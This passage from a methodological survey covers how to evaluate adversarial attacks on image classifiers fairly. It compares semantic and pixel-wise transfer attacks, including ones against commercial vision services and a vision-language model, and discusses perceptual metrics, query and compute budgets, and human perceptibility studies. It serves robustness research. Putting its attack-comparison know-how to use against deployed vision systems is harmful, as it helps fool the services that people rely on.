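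The choice of victim models also matters. With the same surrogate type and budget, OPS had averaged 96.5% on the seven undefended victim models in the study by Wang, Ge and colleagues. The two studies used different victims and images, and only one required every model to classify the original images correctly.

Changing the surrogate had a large effect on transfer. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B at 16/255, the resulting images fooled four ordinary classifiers 78.5% of the time on average, more than OPS achieved with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Sharing an architecture did not help much when only one of the models was adversarially trained. At 4/255, PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 0.4% of the time, and those made on the adversarially trained model fooled the ordinary one 5.6% of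 the time. A fair comparison between a semantic attack and its baseline therefore requires the same surrogate weights, not just the same architecture.

A semantic attack has no pixel budget to reduce, so the 4/255 limit doesn't apply to it. The rest of the protocol does. Researchers can require a chosen wrong label, use a common subset of images that were classified correctly before the attack, and run the attack at a weaker setting as well as its usual one. Targeted transfer is particularly informative for colour and texture attacks, where a victim model may fail just because the picture looks odd. But a targeted rate near zero doesn't prove that the untargeted successes came from damage to the image, since targeted transfer was also close to zero for most pixel-wise attacks.

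### Victims with different labels

So far, the surrogate and victim have had the same classes. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues removed this overlap in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...* They grouped ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, such as "lizard" and "big cat", and trained the surrogates on 15 of them and the victims on the other 15. An attacker who wants the victim to predict "snake" then has no "snake" output on the surrogate to target.

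Their solution starts with a class correspondence matrix. To build it, the attacker sends ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the predicted labels. If the victim often labels lizards as snakes, the attacker can use "lizard" in place of "snake" and run a targeted attack towards "lizard" on the surrogate. This requires a small number of queries to the victim beforehand, but none while making the adversarial images.

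Inkawhich and colleagues report two rates, both on images that the victim classified correctly before the attack. The error rate is the share of these images that the victim misclassifies after the attack, and the targeted success rate is the share that it assigns to the attacker's target class. The table gives averages over six victims at a budget of 16/255. TMIM is a targeted version of MI-FGSM, and FDA makes the surrogate's internal features resemble those of the stand-in class.

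| Desired answer, via stand-in | TMIM error / targeted | FDA error / targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Snake, via lizard | 31.6% / 12.3% | 69.8% / 56.5% |
| Large vehicle, via small vehicle | 26.3% / 6.2% | 75.8% / 65.3% |
| Large vehicle, via boat | 25.2% / 1.1% | 59.9% / 2.1% |

In the last row, FDA caused an error on 60% of the images but almost never the intended one, so one rate should not be used as a substitute for the other. The first two rows show that momentum alone would be a weak baseline for a semantic attack in this setting. The starting pictures also had a large effect. For the snake target, FDA succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures and 32% of clothing pictures, so attacks should be compared on the same mix of classes as well as the same number of images.

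Commercial vision services complicate measurement further because they return several labels, each with a confidence score, from vocabularies that do not match ImageNet's. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) examined these complications in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* by sending adversarial images to Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. For one photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" at 91.7%, "Sphere" at 86.7% and "Baseball" at 78.9%. A test that accepted only the top label would count this acceptable answer as an error.

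Mao and colleagues read each service's responses to the original images and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each of ten ImageNet classes. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold, set separately for each service so that its accuracy on clean images would not drop much. An adversarial image counted as "misclassified" if no acceptable label for the original class remained, and as "matched" if a label for the surrogate's wrong answer appeared. Since a service can return both kinds of label, an image can be matched without being misclassified.

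They tested 180 combinations of surrogate and attack on 200 photographs. These are the average rates over the combinations that used ResNet surrogates:

| Service | Confidence threshold | Misclassified | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Aliyun looks the most robust by one measure and nearly the least robust by the other. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services on these figures, because the results depend on ten classes and a hand-made list of labels. The services may also have changed a good deal since 2022. The comparison between attacks is more useful here. FGSM's misclassification rate was 7 points higher than PGD's and 12 points higher than Carlini-Wagner's, the same order Su and colleagues found on ImageNet classifiers.

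Mao and colleagues are also unusual in reporting significance tests. They fitted regressions to 648 success rates, one for each combination of ResNet surrogate, attack and service. The standard errors describe how much the rates vary between combinations. But all the rates come from the same 200 photographs, so the tests provide little evidence of whether different photographs would give the same result.

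For a semantic attack on such a service, the authors should list the acceptable labels before looking at any attacked images. The service may give a recoloured image new labels for its style or lighting, and if the authors decide afterwards which of these are mistakes, their choices could raise or lower the success rate.

### Victims that answer in text

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and replies in words, so there may be no fixed list of classes. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested transfer to one such model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, with questions from the VQAv2 dataset. The attacker changes only the picture. An untargeted attack succeeds if the reply is wrong under VQAv2's scoring rule, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the reply is the attacker's chosen answer. The clean-correct subset contains the picture-question pairs that every system answered correctly before the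 attack.

To make the images, they ran PGD on the probability that the surrogate assigns to the correct answer. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss is

L = −Σ log P(next token of the correct answer | its earlier tokens, picture, question)

Raising this loss makes the correct answer less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a wrong one, because the model may give the same answer in other words. The success rate must therefore be based on the model's actual replies, and the marking rule must recognise paraphrases. If the rule gives partial credit, the authors should state the score below which an answer counts as wrong. If the model samples its replies at random, they should fix its settings or repeat each question. Otherwise, ordinary variation will be counted as successful attacks.

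Wang, Zheng and colleagues used a surrogate and victim with the same language model in this experiment and varied only the visual encoder, which converts the picture into features, to isolate transfer between encoders. Images made on the standard CLIP encoder transferred weakly to adversarially trained encoders. The design is sound for measuring transfer between encoders, but transfer could be lower to an unrelated system whose language model also differs.

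Semantic attacks need one more check when the victim model answers questions about pictures, because the edit can change the correct answer. Suppose the question is "What colour is the bus?" and the stored answer is "red". If a colour attack turns the bus blue and the model replies "blue", the attack is
 counted as a success because the reply differs from the stored answer, even though the model is correct. The evaluation should either use only questions whose answers the edit leaves unchanged or have people answer the questions again for the edited pictures. A pixel-wise baseline with a small budget seldom changes the correct answer, so skipping this check would inflate only the semantic attack's score.

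## Making budgets comparable

A single number can express the budget of a pixel-wise attack but not a semantic one, so comparing the two requires another way to hold the size of the change equal. Attackers can also raise their success rate by using more attempts, queries, computing time or help from other models.

### Why epsilon has no counterpart

Suppose a colour attack turns a red car blue, changing a typical pixel's RGB values from (200, 60, 60) to (60, 60, 200). Two channels change by 140 levels, so the L-infinity change is 140/255, almost nine times the usual 16/255. The blue car still looks natural, but the same change to a face would look absurd, even though both changes have the same L-infinity size.

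Using the same ε for both attacks doesn't work, whether ε is small or large. Clipping the recoloured pixel to within 16 levels of the original gives (184, 60, 76), which is still red, so the recolouring attack would no longer recolour anything. If ε were raised to 140/255, a pixel-wise attack could turn every photograph grey.

Semantic attacks have their own strength settings, which don't convert into one another. Turning pure red into pure blue takes a hue shift of 240 degrees. The same shift does nothing to a grey pixel, which has no hue, but can change a colour channel of a fully saturated pixel by 255 levels. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained models against eight attacks, with size limits that included 32 for L-infinity noise, 2 for elastic warping, 8,192 for artificial fog and 612,000 for L1 noise. The fog and warping limits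 are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is stronger.

### SSIM, LPIPS and FID

Papers therefore measure how different two images look. Three measures are common, and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used all of them in a large comparison of transfer attacks.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows:

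SSIM = [(2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂)] / [(μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂)]

Here μ and μ′ are the window's mean brightness in the original and altered images, σ² and σ′² are the variances, and s is the covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. The score for a whole image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1.

Many programs convert the pictures to greyscale first, which hides most of a colour change. In greyscale, the red pixel above has a brightness of about 102 and the blue one about 76, so a shift of 140 levels shrinks to about 26. The next table gives the formula's results, using its standard constants, for that recolouring and for random noise that raises half the pixels by 16 levels and lowers the other half by 16.

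| Part of the picture | SSIM after red-to-blue recolouring | SSIM after noise of ±16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly flat | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Strong texture (standard deviation of 40 levels) | 0.92 | 0.93 |

SSIM gives the colour attack a much higher score on a plain wall or a clear sky, but scores the two attacks almost equally on gravel or fur. It also gives geometric attacks low scores, because rotating a picture by a few degrees misaligns the windows being compared, even though a viewer may hardly notice the rotation.

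LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained network, AlexNet in Zhao and colleagues' study, and averages the differences between the network's features for the two images at every position in several layers. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS is sensitive to colour and usually penalises slight shifts in texture less than SSIM does. But AlexNet is an image classifier, and a perturbation that disrupts one classifier's features often disrupts another's, so LPIPS may overstate how visible a strong pixel-wise attack is to people. It also favours any attack that includes LPIPS in its loss, as a diffusion attack easily can.

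FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares two collections of images. It takes features from an Inception v3 classifier, fits a multidimensional normal distribution to each collection, and measures the distance between the two:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + tr(C + C′ − 2√(CC′))

The vectors m and m′ are the mean features, C and C′ are the covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. FID doesn't compare each image with its original, so an attack that only shuffled the images would score a perfect 0, even if it replaced a dog with a cat.

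FID suits diffusion attacks because their outputs still resemble photographs even when they drift from the original. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, two pixel-wise transfer attacks score 94.0 and 77.2, while six unrestricted ones score between 64.8 and 72.0. The unmodified photographs score 57.8 because the paper measures all images against a separate, fixed set of reference statistics. One of its new attacks scores 57.6, slightly lower (better) than the originals. Zhao and colleagues measure FID against the originals, so unmodified photographs score 0. An FID of 66 is therefore close to the clean score in the first paper and far from it in the second, and an FID score is nearly useless without the clean score for comparison.

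One of the six, NatADiff, generates an image from a class label, so there is no original to compare it with. SSIM and LPIPS are therefore undefined for NatADiff, which leaves FID and human judgement.

### How much one L-infinity bound hides

Pixel-wise attacks with the same ε can also differ greatly in visibility. Zhao and colleagues ran PGD and 23 transfer attacks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, all with a budget of 16/255. These are their results for PGD and five of the transfer attacks. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is a logarithmic measure of the average squared pixel change, and a higher value means less change. RFA uses an adversarially trained surrogate, while CDA and BIA train a generator to produce the perturbation.

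| Attack | Success on DenseNet-121 | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 79.6% | 28.1 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| DI-FGSM | 99.0% | 28.0 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 |
| MI-FGSM | 85.7% | 24.9 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 |
| RFA | 77.7% | 24.5 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 |
| CDA | 99.2% | 24.2 | 0.605 | 0.337 | 1,098.6 |
| BIA | 97.1% | 24.6 | 0.537 | 0.400 | 230.5 |

Almost all the transfer attacks changed the pictures more visibly than PGD. BIA was the most visible by LPIPS, with more than twice PGD's score. Part of the reason is that ε limits only the largest change, not the typical one. A PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a typical change of roughly 10 levels per pixel value, and 24.9 to roughly 15. Momentum keeps pushing each pixel in the same direction, so more pixels end up near the limit of 16.

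Zhao and colleagues conclude that visibility and transfer tend to rise together. The trend is real, but DI-FGSM is an exception. It beat PGD by 19 points on DenseNet-121 with practically the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. An attack's visibility ranking can also depend heavily on the measure. RFA had the best SSIM of all the attacks but the second-worst PSNR.

FID is the only measure in the table on which DI-FGSM looks much worse than PGD, but it may be misleading here because it relies on the features of Inception v3, which DI-FGSM fooled far more often than PGD did (69.8% against 43.6%). Across all of Zhao and colleagues' attacks, the rankings by FID and by success on Inception v3 have a correlation of about 0.75. A more disruptive pattern could raise both, so the correlation doesn't establish that fooling Inception v3 itself raises FID.

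When CDA's budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, its LPIPS roughly tripled, from 0.103 to 0.337, while its FID rose from 75.6 to 1,098.6. Its success rate on Inception v3 rose from 34.4% to 97.8%, and the classifier labelled nearly all its images at the larger budget "harp". The higher FID seems to reflect the classifier treating these images alike. So a semantic attack having a lower FID than a pixel-wise baseline is weak evidence that people would find its images more natural.

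Choosing a baseline by its ε can make a semantic attack look better than it is. On DenseNet-121, DI-FGSM at 8/255 succeeded on 91.6% of the images with an LPIPS of 0.062. MI-FGSM at 16/255 was weaker and far more visible, succeeding on 85.7% with an LPIPS of 0.290. However, MI-FGSM succeeded more often than DI-FGSM on Inception v3 (55.8% against 46.4%) and on the vision transformer ViT-B (31.4% against 20.7%). A paper that compares its semantic attack only with MI-FGSM at 16/255 may be using a baseline whose changes are more visible than necessary.

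Zhao and colleagues also had ten graduate students compare 3,000 pairs of attacked images, and the students judged the generator attacks the worst in quality. Attacks can also leave traces that a network can detect. A small network trained on 400 images per attack identified which of 24 attacks had made a new image about 60% of the time, against 4% for guessing, and it recognised the generator attacks perfectly.

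An earlier version of the study, *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (2022), has the same visibility figures at 16/255, but some of its success rates are different. The numbers above are from the later version, published in a journal in 2026.

### When the curves cross

With a measure of visible change, a researcher can compare how much change attacks need to reach a fixed success rate, compare their success rates at a fixed amount of change, or plot one against the other. The invented example below runs a pixel-wise attack and a colour attack at four strengths each.

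| Average LPIPS | Pixel-wise attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 10% |
| 0.10 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 65% | 80% |

A paper could truthfully report either attack as the stronger one, depending on the LPIPS or success rate at which it compares them. At an LPIPS of 0.10, the pixel-wise attack's success rate is 15 percentage points higher than the colour attack's, but at 0.30 it is 15 points lower. The ranking also reverses when success rates are matched. To succeed on 30% of images, the pixel-wise attack needs an LPIPS of about 0.06 and the colour attack needs 0.10. To succeed on 65%, the pixel-wise attack needs 0.30 and the colour attack only about 0.23.

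The ranking of real attacks can also change with ε. On DenseNet-121, MI-FGSM had a higher success rate than CDA at 8/255 (67.2% against 45.4%) but a lower one at 16/255 (85.7% against 99.2%). Part of CDA's lead at 16/255 comes from its more visible changes to the image. The two attacks have almost the same LPIPS at 8/255, but CDA's is higher at 16/255 (0.337 against 0.290). Linear interpolation between CDA's two results suggests a success rate of about 88% at an LPIPS of 0.290, which would cut its lead from 13.5 points to under 3. Two points are too few to make that estimate reliable, but they are enough to show that equal ε and equal LPIPS give different margins.

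**Fixing success and comparing visible change** suits a claim about naturalness, because it shows which attack's images look less altered when all the attacks fool the victim model equally often. However, some attacks cannot reach the chosen success rate at any setting, and tuning the others to reach it requires access to the victim model. Near 100% success, a wide range of strengths gives the same rate, so matching the rate does little to make the attacks comparable. In that case, the researcher should use each attack's weakest setting that reaches the chosen rate.

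**Fixing a perceptual distance and comparing success** is the closest equivalent to fixing an epsilon, and it suits claims about attack strength. But the comparison will miss any change the metric doesn't measure. If a colour attack and a pixel-wise attack are matched on greyscale SSIM, for example, the colour attack can make changes that look much larger to a viewer. Matching the average distance can also mislead, because two attacks may both average 0.15 when one has every image near 0.15 and the other has half its images at 0.02 and half at 0.28. It is safer to cap the distance of each image and count anything above the cap as a failure. Repeating the comparison with a second metric shows whether the winner depends on the choice of metric.

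**Plotting success against distance** over a range of settings avoids reporting only a convenient point. Readers can look up the budget that matters to them and see whether the curves cross. The plot requires several runs per attack and still needs a metric for the horizontal axis. For attacks with no natural strength setting, blending the finished image with the original gives intermediate points, but blending a blue car with a red one produces a purple car that the attack never optimised. For a hue attack, it is better to limit the permitted shift and run the search again.

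Reducing the curve to one average again makes the comparison depend on an arbitrary choice, this time the range of distances. In the example, the average over distances from 0.05 to 0.30 is 53% for the pixel-wise attack and 50% for the colour attack. Over distances from 0.10 to 0.30, both average 57.5%. Anyone who reports an average should fix the range before running the attacks.

### Calibrating strength on a common reference

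Kang and colleagues put attacks on a common scale by measuring how hard each is to defend against, rather than using visual metrics. They needed this scale because they were testing defences against very different attacks, including warping, fog, snow and changes to the coefficients of a JPEG file. A defence could look strong only because the attack was too weak. One of their models, trained against L2 noise, appeared to resist elastic warping at small sizes but failed at larger ones.

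For each attack A, they trained several ResNet-50 models on images attacked with A, doubling the attack size from one model to the next. The "adversarial training accuracy", ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that any of these models achieves when A runs at size ε. At the smallest size they considered, the accuracy of a model trained this way stays within 3 points of the 87% that an ordinary model gets on clean images. At the largest, even that model's accuracy falls below 25%, or the attacked images confuse people.

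Kang and colleagues used L-infinity noise as the reference, at sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 levels. For every other attack, they picked the six sizes whose ATA values were closest to those of the reference. For example, Gabor noise, an attack based on striped patterns, had ten candidate sizes between 6.25 and 3,200. Once the sizes are matched, a model trained against fog loses about as much accuracy to fog at "strength 4" as a model trained against pixel noise loses to pixel noise at the same strength.

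They then score a defended model M against the attack with

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of M's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values)

A UAR of 100 means that model M does as well overall against attack A as models trained against A. As the L-infinity noise used in training increased from 4 to 32 levels, the UAR against L-infinity noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Testing with L-infinity noise alone would have shown steady improvement. A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* extends the collection to nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new.

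An advantage of using this scale to compare attacks is that it requires no judgement about what looks natural. But it matches attacks by how hard they are to defend against, and attacks that match in this way may differ completely in visibility. For example, thick fog and faint noise could have the same strength level. The scale also depends on how well the training worked, and the match is fairly coarse because the size doubles at each step.

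Compute is the bigger obstacle for new semantic attacks. Kang and colleagues trained each model for 90 passes over about 128,000 images, attacking every image on each pass. With a diffusion attack that takes ten seconds per image, training one such model would occupy one processor for more than three and a half years. A substitute that needs less compute is to set each attack's strength so that it fools one reference classifier equally often, then exclude that classifier from the results and compare the attacks on others. Because this method matches attacks by success rate, it still needs a separate check on visibility.

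### Attempts per image

An attack that may try several edits on each photograph, and counts a success if any of them works, has a larger budget than its images reveal. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

SemanticAdv has 17 attributes to choose from, so it can make 17 attempts on each image. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁷, or 83%. A baseline with a 15% chance per attempt would reach 94% with 17 independent attempts. Comparing its single-attempt rate of 15% with the 83% would therefore make it look far weaker than it is.

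Attempts on the same photograph are seldom independent. If every edit succeeds on the same 10% of photographs and fails on the rest, 17 attempts still succeed on only 10%. If the edits instead succeed on entirely different photographs, together they could cover the whole set. The formula therefore illustrates how extra attempts can raise the success rate, but measuring their actual effect requires image-by-image results.

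Extra attempts help the pixel-wise baseline only if something varies between them. Sixteen of Zhao and colleagues' attacks are deterministic and would return the same picture 17 times. Random starts, random resizing, different surrogates or different target classes would each provide variation. The paper should report the success of both attacks after one attempt and after all attempts.

If the attacker uses the victim model to pick the winning attempt, each image sent to it counts as a query, up to 17 in total. An attacker who can send only one image must choose it using the surrogate, and the success rate should then count only that image.

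### Queries to the victim

A transfer attack does not query the victim model while it builds an image. The new attacks in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* query the victim and use the probabilities it returns to adjust the latent of a diffusion model at several denoising steps. They make at most Q queries at the starting latent and at most Q more after each of T = 5 steps, so an image takes up to 6Q queries, which is 360 for Q = 60 and 720 for Q = 120.

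The best unguided version cut the average accuracy of eleven victims to 12.1% with 720 queries per image. The strongest transfer attack in the comparison, a version of APA, cut it to 17.7% without any queries. This result is useful to an attacker who can choose whether to query the victims, but it doesn't show that the new search is better. Ordinary pixel-wise Square Attack with 720 queries would be a closer baseline. The new attack must also be rerun for each victim, so attacking all eleven with one photograph could take 7,920 queries, while a transfer attacker can reuse the same adversarial image.

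The same paper illustrates why the total matters. One of its additions searches for a slightly altered text prompt at each step and uses up to 305 extra queries per image. The next table shows the victims' average accuracy, so lower is better for the attacker. The three attacks differ in how they use the victim's probabilities.

| Attack on the latent | 360 queries, no prompt search | 665 queries, with prompt search | 720 queries, no prompt search |
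|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| NES | 24.2% | 16.3% | 12.6% |
| SignHunter | 22.5% | 13.2% | 14.3% |

Prompt search helps all three attacks if its queries are not counted. When the total number of queries is similar, it helps only SignHunter, and the other two attacks do better using those queries on the latent.

Allowing more queries can improve an attack's image quality but lower its success rate. Latent-HSJA, an attack that sees only the victim's predicted label, starts from an image of another class and moves gradually towards the original. On ResNet-50, raising its limit from 360 to 7,200 queries improved its FID from 67.5 to 60.9, but the victim's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%. The attack's images ended up so close to the decision boundary that the victim classified many of them correctly again after their pixel values were rounded to whole numbers for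 saving. A comparison at a single query limit would miss this trade-off.

The standard and semantic attacks should have the same query limit. Attacks that stop at the first success often use fewer queries than their limit, so the paper should also report the average number of queries each attack used.

### Computing time

In Li and colleagues' tests, variance tuning seemed to owe its advantage to extra computation, and Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared it with DI-FGSM. On one pair of models, variance tuning with 20 copies of the image per step beat DI-FGSM with a single copy by 68.6% to 65.4%, but DI-FGSM won by 76.5% to 68.6% when both used 20 copies.

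Giving every attack the same number of steps isn't quite fair either. Zhao and colleagues used ten steps for MI-FGSM, whose transfer peaks early, and 50 steps with five copies of the image at each step for DI-FGSM, which takes longer to converge. MI-FGSM therefore used 10 gradient calculations per image and DI-FGSM used 250, so some of DI-FGSM's advantage in the earlier table comes from extra computation. A sensible rule is to set the same maximum number of gradient calculations for every attack and let each use as many as improve its results.

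Query and gradient counts can still leave out most of the computation in a diffusion attack. The unguided attack above makes ten passes through the diffusion model's noise predictor, excluding preparation. Prompt search adds about 300 more, so the versions with and without it have very different running times despite similar query totals. Papers should report seconds per image on the same hardware, including the time to invert the photograph and fine-tune any model on it.

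Generator attacks such as CDA need a long training run, then a single pass per image. Suppose training takes 500,000 gradient calculations and the iterative baseline takes 50 per image. The generator uses less computation overall only after 10,000 images, so training computation needs its own line in the results.

### Outside models and data

Most recent diffusion attacks start from a model pretrained on a very large image dataset. The score-based attack above, for example, uses Stable Diffusion 2.0. Natural Color Fool needs a segmentation model and a colour library, while MI-FGSM needs only its surrogate model.

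Access to a diffusion model can't be converted into a number of gradient calculations, and banning the model would rule out any attack that depends on it. Authors should instead list every outside model and dataset, and add at least one baseline that is allowed to use them too, such as DiffPGD, which passes a pixel-wise perturbation through a diffusion model. If the outside material includes extra classifiers, the pixel-wise attack should get them as additional surrogates. Authors should also check whether the test photographs were in the outside model's training data, since a generator may reconstruct its training images unusually well.

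### What to equalise and what to report

| Budget | Equalise | Only report |
|---|---|---|
| Visible change | Success or perceptual distance, at several levels; repeat with a second metric | L-infinity size of a semantic edit; the attack's own setting, such as hue angle or latent radius |
| Image quality as a set | The images and reference statistics used for FID | FID of the untouched photographs |
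| Attempts per image | Maximum number, and who chooses among them | Success after one attempt |
| Queries to the victim | Type of answer returned; maximum number, including queries for any add-on | Average number used |
| Computing time | Ceiling on gradient calculations for iterative attacks, with each free to stop earlier | Seconds per image; cost of training or fine-tuning a generator |
| Outside models and data | Extra classifiers; the same diffusion model for at least one baseline | Every other model and dataset, and any overlap with the test images |

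## Testing whether people notice the change

Perceptual metrics compute a distance between images, but only people can confirm how an image looks. Researchers can ask people whether they would still give the image its original label, or whether they think someone altered it. An image can pass one of these tests and fail the other. A bright green dog is obviously altered but still a dog, while a handwritten 3 with two extra strokes may look like an ordinary 8.

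*Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured label preservation and realism separately for attacks that adjust the style or noise settings of an image generator. Three crowd workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial images, and their majority vote matched the original label for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. Other workers then judged whether images were real or generated. They judged 74.7% of the generator's unaltered images to be real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The style edits almost always preserved the label but made the images look slightly less real. Because the baseline was generated images, the result doesn't show how the adversarial images compare with photographs.

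### What a pixel-norm bound can promise

Papers on pixel-wise attacks seldom asked people whether they noticed the change or whether the label still fit. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that most of them implicitly assumed people could not tell the altered input from the original. The reasoning is that if no pixel changes visibly, the picture looks unaltered and so keeps its label. This holds for very small perturbation budgets, but the budgets in common use are often larger.

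Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed bird photographs to 330 people and asked whether each one was altered. People did poorly at budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, but they spotted most altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Each participant saw ten photographs in all five versions, including the original, which probably made the changes easier to spot. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people saw altered images beside the originals and rated the changes from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets of 1 to 8 levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32.

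People can also miss much larger changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that participants flagged 42% of its M-Attack-V2 images at a budget of 16 levels and 27.4% at 8. These rates can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, because someone who flags 42% of both altered and clean images isn't telling them apart.

The same paper compared four attacks at a budget of 16. Ten people each saw 40 adversarial images, believing that half were altered, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the AnyAttack images, 54% of the SSA-CWA images and about 30% for each of the two M-Attack versions. These figures are not detection rates, because everyone had to pick half of the images and the average was therefore fixed at 50%. But the results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' metrics, which also showed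 that visibility can vary widely at the same epsilon.

An attack that stays within a norm bound can also change an image's correct label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their best classifier, which they had trained adversarially, misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled those images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid because they no longer fitted their original label. For 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

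Leaving out the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%. The success rate of a pixel-wise baseline can therefore include "errors" that people would make too. Three raters from the research team are too few to estimate the share of invalid images precisely. That share could also be quite different for larger photographs, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide.

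*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows the reverse problem, using norm-bounded changes to handwritten digits that were meant to alter the label people give but not the model's prediction. People agreed on a new label for 48 of 100 images in one set and 14 of 100 in another. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports that adversarial perturbations also made people less accurate when they saw the images only briefly. Flipped versions of the same perturbations reduced accuracy less, so added noise doesn't fully explain the effect.

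### SCOOTER step by step

Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER to test whether people notice a semantic attack's changes. It recruits participants through Prolific, an online service for paid studies, and takes about 18 minutes:

1. **Colour vision.** Participants identify the digits in five coloured dot patterns, one of which contains no digit. A single mistake disqualifies them, because someone who cannot see a colour change would make a colour attack look better than it is.
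2. **Comprehension.** After reading examples of filters, recolouring, noise and sharpened edges, participants see six pairs of images and must pick the modified one in at least five. The researchers made these modifications by hand in a photo editor, so the examples do not train people to spot a particular attack.
3. **Ratings.** Each participant rates 50 random originals and 50 random adversarial images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
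4. **Attention.** Six further images serve as checks. Three have obvious, severe distortions, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular rating. Anyone who fails two or more is excluded.
5. **Analysis.** A mixed-effects model estimates the gap between the average ratings of originals and adversarial images, allowing for the fact that people rated different pictures. An equivalence test then checks whether the gap lies between −0.2 and +0.2.

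The ratings went through one major revision. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov et al., 2024) described a prototype that used a slider from −100 to +100. The researchers could not calculate a sample size in advance because nobody had established how large a typical effect was, so they planned to recruit 690 people per attack. In the finished framework, 50 are enough.

Both that number and the bounds of 0.2 come from simulations. Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. For SAE, the average rating of the originals ranged from 0.748 to 1.114 across these groups, which is within 0.2 of the full-sample average of 0.921. The bounds therefore reflect how much the average rating of real photographs varies between groups. They are a reasonable convention, but they don't mark where people begin to notice a change.

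### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that two averages are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. A non-significant result may mean that the averages are equal, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect the difference. A researcher could therefore make an attack look imperceptible by recruiting very few people.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is at or beyond one of the bounds. SCOOTER uses two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests whether the gap is above −0.2 and the other whether it is below +0.2, and both must be significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the gap's 90% confidence interval to lie between the bounds. The four studies below are invented.

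| Study | Originals | Altered images | Gap, with 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, few viewers | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 (−0.15 to 0.45) | No | No |
| B, many viewers | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) | Yes | Yes |
| C, many viewers | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | No | Yes |
| D, many viewers | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 (0.80 to 1.00) | Yes | No |

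Studies A and C find no significant difference, but only C supports a claim that the images look alike, because the true gap in A could easily be 0.4. Study B finds a real difference that is too small to matter under the chosen bounds.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a user study of cAdv, an attack that recolours pictures with a colourisation network. Workers saw an original and its adversarial version for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the cAdv image 47.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell the two apart. The paper concludes that workers had a hard time distinguishing them. But at least ten workers judged each of the 600 pairs. If those 6,000 or more judgements were independent, the margin of error would be only about 1.3 points, and the difference from 50% would be statistically significant.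 Whether 47.6% is close enough to 50% depends on a bound that researchers should choose before collecting the data.

### Six attacks that people noticed

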